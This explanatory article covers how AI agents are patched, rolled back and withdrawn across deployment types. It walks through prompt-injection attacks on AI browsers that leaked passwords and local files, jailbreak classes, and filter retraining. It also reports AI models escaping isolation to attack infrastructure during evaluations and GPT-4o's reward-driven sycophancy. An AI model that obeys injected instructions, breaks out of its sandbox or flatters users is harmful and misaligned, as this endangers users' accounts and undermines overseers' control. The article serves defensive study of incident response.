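# How deployed AI agents are patched and recalled, from hosted assistants to blockchain-based agents

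## What it means to patch or recall a deployed agent

An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it use tools and act toward a goal, such as booking a flight, editing files or answering email. Developers find faults in agents after release, and someone then has to change, disable or withdraw the copies already in use. How far anyone can do this depends on who holds the agent's parts: the model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training), the program around the model, the credentials that let the agent into accounts, and in some designs the cryptographic keys that authorise changes to its code.

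When an assistant runs entirely on its maker's servers, the maker can replace it once and every user gets the new version. If people have instead downloaded a model to thousands of their own machines, the publisher can offer a corrected version but has to rely on them to install it. Many agents fall between these cases, with several firms each controlling a part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and individual developers often controlled only some of the remaining parts.

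### The layers a fix may have to reach

A language model alone takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, sending it a prompt, carrying out the action its output specifies, adding the result to the text and calling it again. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls this whole program the "harness", though other writers call it scaffolding or agent software. The paper divides the harness into eight components, including tool interfaces, memory, permission rules and sandboxing (limits on the files and networks that the agent's code can access).

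*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) expresses the same division in symbols. An agent is a pair (M, H), a model M with fixed weights and a harness H, and it works with stored material ρ = (m, s), where m is memory and s is the set of installed skills and tools. At each step, the harness builds a context c = φ(τ, ρ) from the history τ and the stored material. The model generates an output from c, and a second harness function, ψ, either turns that output into an operation or blocks it. Retraining changes M, a new input filter changes φ, and a new rule about forbidden actions changes ψ. None of these fixes changes ρ, so a malicious skill or a poisoned memory entry stays there until someone deletes it.

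Dividing a deployed agent into seven layers makes it easier to trace a fix. The first is the model's weights. The second is the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's request) and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The third is the software that runs the agent's loop. The fourth is the tools and add-on skills. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as a browser or a payment service, and skills are packages of instructions or code that a user installs, often from a third party. The fifth is the credentials the agent works with, such as passwords, session cookies and access tokens. The sixth is memory, which is whatever the agent keeps between sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) notes that text that reaches memory can return in later sessions. The seventh is the running tasks, which may have started under the old version.

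The layers outside the weights can make a large difference to behaviour. Gertler and colleagues report that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of tasks on a coding benchmark in one harness and 12% in another. They also describe an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security evaluations and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The figure comes from preliminary experiments on that one test, but it suggests that a developer can fix a good deal without retraining, and that anyone who runs the same weights in different software may lose the fix.

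Some coding agents now edit their own tools and configuration, so the harness can change between releases, between runs and during a single run. When a developer patches version 2.1, few of the copies in use may still match it.

### Four architectures

A deployment architecture is the arrangement of who runs, controls and can change each part of an agent. Four of them cover most cases.

In a hosted assistant, one provider runs the model and the agent software on its own servers. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. In an enterprise deployment, a business configures an agent on a vendor's platform or installs one on infrastructure it controls, and may choose which model version to use. Staufer and colleagues use the agents of HubSpot, a marketing software company, as an example, and describe the result as a joint product of platform and customer in which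 neither fully controls the other's contribution. With a locally run, open-weight agent, the user has downloaded both the program and the model. A blockchain-based agent keeps some of its logic or money in a smart contract, a program that the computers of a blockchain network store and run. Changing the contract requires an upgrade key, if its developers provided for one. The model itself normally runs on an ordinary server elsewhere.

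| Layer | Hosted assistant | Enterprise deployment | Locally run agent with open weights | Blockchain-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Model provider; customer where it can choose the version or hosts the model | User, machine by machine | Whoever runs the model's server |
| System prompt and filters | Provider | Vendor and customer | User | Operator of the server |
| Agent software | Provider | Vendor; customer in private installations | User, who installs or declines updates | Operator for ordinary code; upgrade-key holders for contracts; nobody if no key exists |
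| Tools and add-on skills | Provider; outside firms for connected services | Customer's administrators, vendor, outside firms | User; skill authors for new versions | Operator; authors of the contracts it calls |
| Credentials | User and the services that issued them; provider for stored copies | Customer's administrators and issuing services | User and issuing services | Holders of the signing keys |
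| Memory | Provider; user through settings | Customer and vendor | User | Operator for ordinary storage; normally nobody for records on the chain |
| Running tasks | Provider; user for their own tasks | Customer and vendor | User | Operator; nobody for a transaction that is already final |

The entries describe typical cases, and individual products may differ. The blockchain column is inferred from how smart contracts work, and a given project may have handed its keys to one person, a committee or no one. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop a task in only 20 of the 30 agents, and found none for four agents that act autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or retract the whole deployment.

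"Locally run" is also ambiguous, because it can describe the software, the model or both. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agents whose software anyone can download and alter, but they ordinarily call models on the companies' servers. The company can then change the model even for a user who never installs an update, but it cannot force a change to the program on that user's machine. A firm may also offer a hosted assistant built on open weights, in which case it can replace its own copy of the model but not the copies other people have.

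### Patching, withdrawing and recalling

A patch is a change that removes or reduces a fault while the agent stays in use. A rollback returns the agent to an earlier version, which helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Disabling switches off an agent, or one of its functions, and leaves it in place. Withdrawal ends the supply of new copies or new access, and existing copies may keep running. Recall concerns those existing copies: somebody returns them, disables them or takes them out of use. (Product law has definitions of its own.)

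Withdrawing a hosted assistant is nearly the same as recalling it, since every use passes through the provider's servers. Withdrawing a downloadable model does not recall the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but that no one can roll back all the existing copies. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot guarantee that users will adopt it.

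The most developed account of what a provider can do after release is a framework by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They sort the options into five groups:

1. User-based restrictions: blocking particular people or groups, or limiting access to an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits: caps on prompts per hour, on calls to other programs, or on the number of users or applications.
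3. Capability or feature restrictions: filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take in, limiting its autonomy, or training a dangerous capability out of it.
4. Use case restrictions: banning high-stakes applications, cutting off tools, or offering a narrower model.
5. Shutdown: removing the model from the market, powering off the hardware that hosts it, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

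The groups contain 20 options in total, and only two consist mainly of further training. Almost all the others rely on the developer controlling the connection between the user and the model. Users who hold the weights can run the model without that connection, which is why the paper's abstract warns that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Theft of a closed model has the same effect. The paper's first recommendation is therefore that developers of the most capable models keep control over access.

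O'Brien and colleagues also separate containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which repairs the cause. Blocking an account is containment and can take minutes. Remediation may need changes to the model, followed by tests that the repair works and has not broken something else. Shutting a system down has its own drawbacks, which grow with use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, before other products depended on it. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products would hesitate longer.

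The 2023 framework focuses on correcting the model, but agents have other layers that restricting the model does not affect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, has responders first revoke credentials, block outbound traffic and freeze queues of pending work, and only then adjust prompts, patch software components or remove dangerous tools. *AIR* (2026) builds containment, recovery and measures against recurrence into the agent's execution loop, though a badly written rule can protect too little or block too much. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work between AI providers, which retrain models, roll them back or revoke access to them, and the organisations that operate the systems, which disable applications and contain compromised integrations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among the technical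 problems that remain unsolved.

### Four measures of recall capability

Recall capability is a responsible party's ability to fix or stop the copies of an agent that are already running. Four measures describe it.

Reach is the share of running copies that a party can fix or stop. If a vendor can change 7,000 of 10,000 running copies, its reach is 70%. Calculating reach requires knowing the total number of running copies, and for downloaded software often nobody knows it. A party may also deliberately use less than its full reach. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a provider caps usage for everyone except emergency services and energy companies, because their sudden loss of the model could do more harm than the fault.

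Delay is the time from when the responsible party learns of the fault until the fix takes effect on the copies within reach. The third measure is whether users can refuse the fix, either by declining an update or by leaving a protective setting off. An optional fix may protect few users even if it is available to all of them.

Completeness is how much of the fault the fix removes, and it is the easiest aspect of a fix to overstate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states that "a blocked event, a repaired active object and repaired descendants are different outcomes". Suppose an agent has saved a malicious instruction and later written two skills based on it. A filter that stops one harmful action blocks an event. Deleting the saved instruction repairs the active object, but the two skills are descendants that still have to be found and repaired.

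### One fault, followed through the layers

An agent can leak a password by following instructions hidden in a web page. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated it in July 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A user asked for a summary of a Reddit page where one comment contained hidden instructions. The agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time password, read it in the user's open Gmail account and posted both the address and the password in a reply to the comment.

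The most obvious repair is to train the model to give less weight to instructions that arrive inside data. When the model is hosted, developers can deliver this repair to all users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, itself a trained language model, that searches for injections that succeed against the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against those attacks and rolled it out to all Atlas users. The company also used the findings to look for improvements in monitoring, in the instructions placed in the model's context and in system-level safeguards. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this kind of training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and OpenAI expects that the problem will probably never be fully solved.

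*SecPO* (2026) observes that a developer can separate trusted instructions from untrusted data either in the model's weights or in the system around the model. The strictest way to do this in the agent software is with a rule that holds whatever the model outputs. Perplexity added such a rule after the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a calendar invitation could make its Comet browser open local files and send out their contents. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the rule is on by default, but Zenity found a way around the first version, and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. Hard rules can have flaws, but they are easier to test than a model's judgement.

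The same invitation could also send Comet into the user's 1Password vault, an attack that relied on the default settings of 1Password's browser extension. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in automatically. Updating Perplexity's model would change neither setting. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in passwords, and Perplexity let users bar the agent from chosen sites. The two companies took 88 and 102 days from the report to deliver these measures. The strongest measures were off by default, so users who never opened the settings page remained exposed.

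Patching quickly can mean shipping an incomplete fix. Perplexity had a first fix for the Reddit attack within two days, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. A later version appeared to work on 13 August, 19 days after the report, yet Chaikin and Sahib found after publication on 20 August that the company had still not fully mitigated this kind of attack. A fix at one company also does not protect another company's customers. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* covers a related credential theft that worked on all six AI browsers and browser agents the security company LayerX tested. OpenAI fixed it, LayerX says Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three vendors never replied.

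Three problems can remain even when the new model and the new software both work. A task that began before the update may continue under the old version. If the agent saved the hidden instruction to memory, the instruction can re-enter the context in a later session. The stolen password still opens the account until the user changes it or the service cancels it.

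## Hosted assistants: changing the system on the provider's servers

The provider of a hosted assistant can reach every running copy, unless someone has stolen the weights. Fixing a fault quickly is harder, because the provider has to notice it, find its cause and get a working fix onto all its servers.

### From complaint to repair

Providers learn of faults from automated tests, traffic monitoring, outside researchers and user complaints. Complaints are hard to interpret because a language model can answer the same prompt well one minute and badly the next. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback.

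During triage, the next step, engineers try to reproduce the fault, estimate how many requests it affects and find the layer responsible. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to the software around the model, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so retraining the model would not have helped.

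Once engineers know which layer is at fault, they choose a fix and usually try it on a small "canary" group before extending it to everyone. They then rerun the cases that failed, check that older abilities still work and repeat the tests on every platform that serves the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on input and output filters, reports that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure worked as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid). Such bugs would defeat even a perfect filter, which is a reason to test the complete system and not only the part that changed.

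### Six instruments and how to undo them

An account ban affects one user and leaves the fault in place for everyone else. The other five instruments can change the system for all users: adding a filter, editing the system prompt, changing the routing (which model or group of servers handles a request), restoring older weights, and training the model further.

Published cases give a rough idea of how long such changes take. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in one night and took about 24 hours to restore the model's previous version (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains a small filter against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

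| Instrument | Speed | What undoing it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Can take minutes | The user's access, exactly |
| Filter | 16–24 hours for Sangfor's retrained filter | The old filter, if the provider saved it |
| System prompt | One night for GPT-4o | The old text, exactly |
| Routing | 12 days for Anthropic's 2025 fix to go from first deployment to all its own platforms | The old routing rules |
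| Older weights | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | The newer version, if the provider saved it |
| New training | Usually slowest, since training and a full set of tests come first | The earlier model, but only from saved weights |

Engineers cannot remove one thing a trained model has learned, so they reverse new training by loading a copy saved beforehand. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a model, partly by how long the change lasts. An instruction added to a single request lasts only for that request, retraining creates a permanent new version, and continual learning builds each change on earlier ones. Continual learning is the hardest to reverse, because undoing a bad third round of training by going back to the second also loses whatever the fourth and fifth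 rounds added. Sangfor avoids this problem by training each new filter from the same base model on all the data it has kept, so it can remove a bad round's effects completely.

Even exactly reversing a change can have surprising effects if other parts of the system have changed since. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the compiler that translates their code for Google's chips.

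### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's account gives most of the dates:

- 24 April (Thursday): OpenAI starts the rollout, and completes it the next day.
- 26–27 April: Staff watch early usage and feedback. By Sunday they can see that the model is not behaving as they expected.
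- Late on 27 April: They edit the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- 28 April: They begin to return all traffic to the previous version.
- 29 April: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces that the rollback is complete for free users and that paid users will follow, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).
- 2 May: OpenAI publishes its longer explanation. GPT-4o traffic is back on the earlier version.

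OpenAI took hours from the Sunday to make a partial fix and about two days to make a full one. It could have restored the old version faster, but it spread the rollback over 24 hours to keep the service stable. By then the faulty model had been the default for several days in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

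The likely cause of the fault helps explain why the A/B test missed it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also use those ratings as a measure of success, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well in the tests. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy evaluations and to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

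### Faults that took weeks to find

Sycophancy on that scale was hard to miss. Anthropic's two post-mortems cover six less conspicuous faults, most of which lasted longer.

| Fault | Went live | Fixed | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting of some requests to the Sonnet 4 model | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | 30–42 days |
| Stray foreign characters and syntax errors in output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
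| Compiler bug in the choice of the next token | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September, depending on the model | About 9–18 days |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The misrouting fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic took longer to notice the fault than to fix it. It began investigating only in late August, roughly three weeks after the fault began, and deployed a first fix on 4 September. The fix was slower to reach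 partner clouds, and Amazon's Bedrock service was still receiving it when Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic's standard evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules, though worth having, also slowed diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the affected conversations.

The deletion bug of 2026 got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Nolan (2026) reported users' complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

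Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort and announced the change inside Claude Code. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, and the company eventually restored the old one for everyone. Claude Code, like Codex, pairs a program on the user's computer with a hosted model, and Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in a numbered release of that program.

### Turning a few attacks into a new filter

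Jailbreaks differ from ordinary faults because people are constantly looking for new ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that attackers had broken even the best defences within hours of release. They proposed that providers watch for successful attacks and quickly block the whole class each belongs to.

Their benchmark uses six attack strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. The defence starts with a few successful examples of each. Another language model then writes up to 1,000 variations per strategy, covering different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. The variations, mixed with harmless prompts, are used to train a separate filter model that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

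After one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from proliferation. The average success rate across both groups was 12% without the variations and about 1.3% with the full set. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

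The benchmark assumes that a provider can recognise a successful attack after the answer has gone out. Peng and colleagues accept that recognising it then may be too late if one answer can do great harm. Their approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, where the provider has time to intervene. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it.

Later research tested whether filters can keep up with new attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed filter eventually becomes ineffective as attacks change, and combined continual retraining with active monitoring for radically new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrained a filter on unusual-looking prompts, with little loss of accuracy on familiar ones. The filter adapted more slowly to attacks written in Zulu or encoded in Base64.

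The system that Ming and colleagues describe has been in commercial use since April 2026. When Sangfor's security team confirms that a threat is getting through, it supplies at least 30 examples. Language models use them to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and automated checks send faulty samples back for repair. The training set then gives extra weight to samples that the current filter gets wrong. A new version can go live if its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, is at least 95 on the new threat and drops no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 falls when a filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

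A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours using the company's older manual method. These times start when the team begins confirming a threat, so they exclude the time the threat went unnoticed. They also exclude the review before release. The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the security team took over. So far the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, but an attack on an agent may unfold over many steps.

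In the same tests, AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.8 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, because such text looks ordinary and never triggered retraining. Sangfor's filter rose from 21.6 to 99.0. Whether such a filter protects users or censors them depends on who decides what counts as misinformation, and a provider can deploy a protective rule or a censoring one equally fast.

### Mistakes that reach everyone at once

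A provider can deliver a fix to every user within a day, but a mistake can spread just as quickly. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic reached all of ChatGPT in two days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the "autoswitcher" that picks a model for each prompt was broken and sent prompts to the wrong one. If users installed updates themselves, some would still have the old version when a bad one came out. They would avoid the fault, and comparing the two groups might help reveal it.

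Providers can reproduce some of that contrast by releasing changes in stages, though results so far are mixed. OpenAI ran its A/B test and Anthropic used canary groups, yet the faults got through, because providers can detect only the problems they measure in an early group. With more time, they would catch some of the subtler ones. In 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use before wider release, for any change that might make its models less capable.

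When a fix is urgent, though, a soak period leaves most users exposed for longer. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o suggests a compromise in which engineers contain the harm with an easily removed change to the system prompt while they prepare the full rollback. Even a small prompt edit needs testing. The two-sentence instruction that Anthropic withdrew on 20 April limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. It had passed weeks of internal tests, but a broader evaluation later showed that it lowered performance by 3%.

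Central control has so far helped providers end mistakes more than prevent them. OpenAI removed the sycophantic model within days, without needing any user's cooperation. The longer cases suggest that providers would gain most from noticing faults sooner, and disclosing changes could help them do so. Users' reports led Anthropic to several of its faults, but users could only guess at what had changed. Anthropic itself did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August 2025 with that day's change to its servers. A public, dated list of changes would let outsiders look for such connections. OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the April update proactively and that its release notes contained too little detail.

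### Silent updates

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users, without corresponding public disclosure. Changes to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules can all count.

They scored nine model providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and retirement policies. They used four separate questions for seven companies that host other firms' models. One person scored all the companies from public documents and ordinary access to each provider's API (the interface through which other programs call a model), and a co-author audited the evidence.

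The nine providers earned 44% of the available points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but many developers use a general name that the provider can point at a new version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Only two of the nine published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclosed which exact version the chatbot was using.

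Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one tested. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but does not match these names to the dated versions in OpenAI's API. If a provider patches a model five times after publishing its safety report, the patches may have made the model safer, but readers of the report cannot check. Six of the nine also have terms of service that ban or may discourage independent benchmarking.

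Abraham and Bucknall's results show that better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, labels each deployed model with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so anyone who recorded the hash during a test can later call the identical version. Because the study measured disclosure, it does not show how often providers make silent changes or whether those changes do harm.

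They propose three triggers for disclosure. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to log any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a routing rule within a fixed period. They could reasonably object that details of a new filter help attackers, but they can log that a filter changed without describing how it works. Some entries of this type already exist. For example, on 7 October 2026, OpenAI recorded in its developer change log that it had updated the model behind the general name "chat-latest".

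### Withdrawing a whole model

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that consumers had no notice period. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest new equivalent.

Users protested immediately. One Reddit post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, describes people who had built their working routines around the model, were attached to its personality, or resented losing the choice. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again,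 and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

No individual user could refuse the removal, but together users got OpenAI to reverse it within five days. This is a safety concern because OpenAI restored GPT-4o despite having acknowledged a week earlier, in a post that Willison quotes, that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, and might have refused to restore the model if it had. Still, a provider that withdraws a popular model over a moderate risk should expect pressure to bring it back.

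The second removal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more of the warmth and customisation users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Business, enterprise and education customers could use the model in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counts 641 days from GPT-4o's release to its retirement from ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default model.

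Developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once its retirement has been announced, but the model keeps working until its shutdown date, which gives time to customers who have built products on a fixed version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that one GPT-4o version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", left the API on 17 February 2026 after three months' notice. The earliest version was due to follow on 23 October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end of GPT-4o in the API, 17 months after the model was first removed from ChatGPT.

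A model can stay available even longer on other companies' servers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. A provider withdrawing a dangerous model would also have to get its hosting partners to withdraw it.

Users protested again when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Some supporters of GPT-4o have changed their demand, and in October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights so that the company would not have to keep running it. If OpenAI did so, it could no longer withdraw GPT-4o.

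## Enterprise deployments: pinned versions and private installations

OpenAI did not need customers' permission to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version. Businesses that build an agent into their own work usually want more say over such changes, so a fix may have to pass through several organisations before it reaches the agent.

### Three routes to a working agent

Some businesses use an agent that a vendor runs as a service, as HubSpot's customers do. The vendor updates the software on its own servers, so customers get the new version without installing anything. If the fault is in the model, though, the vendor may have to wait for the model's developer to correct it and then decide when to adopt the corrected version. Part of a fault can also persist after the vendor's fix because of a customer's own instructions and connected tools.

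Other businesses write their own agent software and call a model through a cloud company. The model's developer corrects the model, the cloud company adds the new version to its catalogue, and the customer tests it and switches over. Any of these steps can be slow. Anthropic's fix for misrouted requests, for example, was slow to reach Amazon's Bedrock service.

In a private installation, the customer or a contractor runs a copy of the model on infrastructure it controls, sometimes on a network with no internet connection. Someone has to bring in, test and install each new version, and the developer may have no way to check whether anyone has done so.

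| Form | Path of a fix to the model | Who can delay it | Who can stop the agent quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's agent, run as a service | Developer, vendor, all customers | Developer and vendor | Vendor; customer for its own use |
| Pinned model in a cloud | Developer, cloud company, customer's tests, customer's software | Developer, cloud company and customer | Customer; cloud company, by no longer serving the version |
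| Private or disconnected installation | Developer, contractor or customer, security tests, installation | Contractor, customer and security reviewers | Whoever runs the installation |

Fixing even a minor fault can involve several of these parties. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with partner companies and the government to get the agency suitable access, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government.

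### What pinning delays

A developer who pins a version requests a specific dated release instead of a general name such as "deepseek-chat", and keeps getting that release after newer ones come out. A correction to the model's weights then reaches the agent only when the developer changes the version in the agent's settings or the provider retires the old version.

On a model's retirement date, a platform can automatically move the remaining customers to a successor or reject their calls. An automatic upgrade keeps the agent running, but on a model the customer may never have tested. Rejecting the calls avoids that risk but breaks the agent. A company might reasonably choose automatic upgrades for an internal search tool and refuse them for an agent that issues payments.

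Retirement dates also limit how long a customer can neglect a fix. A customer who does nothing keeps the fault from the day the corrected version comes out until the day the old one retires. That can be months, as with the three months' notice for "chatgpt-4o-latest" or the 143 days for which Amazon kept listing Claude 3 Haiku after Anthropic had retired it. Customers value long notice because it gives them time to rebuild and test their products, but it also means a known fault can stay in use longer.

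A cloud company has much more power to stop agents that use pinned models than to repair them. A customer who pins a model version can delay a patch but can't stop the company from withdrawing that version, because the model runs on the company's servers. The company could stop serving a dangerous version before its planned retirement, which would immediately disable every agent that depended on it.

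Pinning also fixes only the model's weights, which may be less than customers expect. The provider can still change the servers and filters around them. The August 2025 compiler bug, for example, altered Claude's output without changing the model's weights.

### Why customers accept the delay

Suppose an insurer has an agent that reads claims and enters the results in a database. Its staff have adjusted the agent's instructions to suit one version of a model and tested the agent on 5,000 old claims. A newer version might read claims more accurately but write dates in a different order, which the database would reject. Until the insurer reruns its tests, staying on the old version is the cautious choice, even if the new one fixes a fault elsewhere.

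Staff adapt to a particular model too. According to a Scientific American article on the Pentagon's use of Claude, "every AI model fails in its own characteristic ways." People who have learned to catch one model's typical mistakes may miss the mistakes its replacement makes.

Certification can add to the delay. Before the US Defense Department approves a new Claude model for operational use, cloud companies and the department test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

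The department has to repeat this work even when the new model mainly corrects a fault. According to the US District Court, engineers cannot update an installed Claude model as they would ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Even when the repair to the model's behaviour is small, the evaluators therefore cannot assume that everything else about the model has stayed the same.

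### Repairing an agent around its model

One way to shorten the wait is to leave the approved model unchanged and patch a separate program that checks its actions. Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose such a design in *The Alignment Flywheel*. The model drafts an action or a plan, a second program called the "Safety Oracle" rates the draft, and an enforcement layer allows or blocks it.

The Oracle returns a safety score *s* and a number *u* that measures its uncertainty about the score. The surrounding system adds another measure of uncertainty, *u*ₐ, which is high when reviewers have checked few cases of the same type. If *u* or *u*ₐ reaches its threshold, the enforcement layer holds the action and sends it for review. Otherwise, it blocks drafts with an unsafe score and allows the rest.

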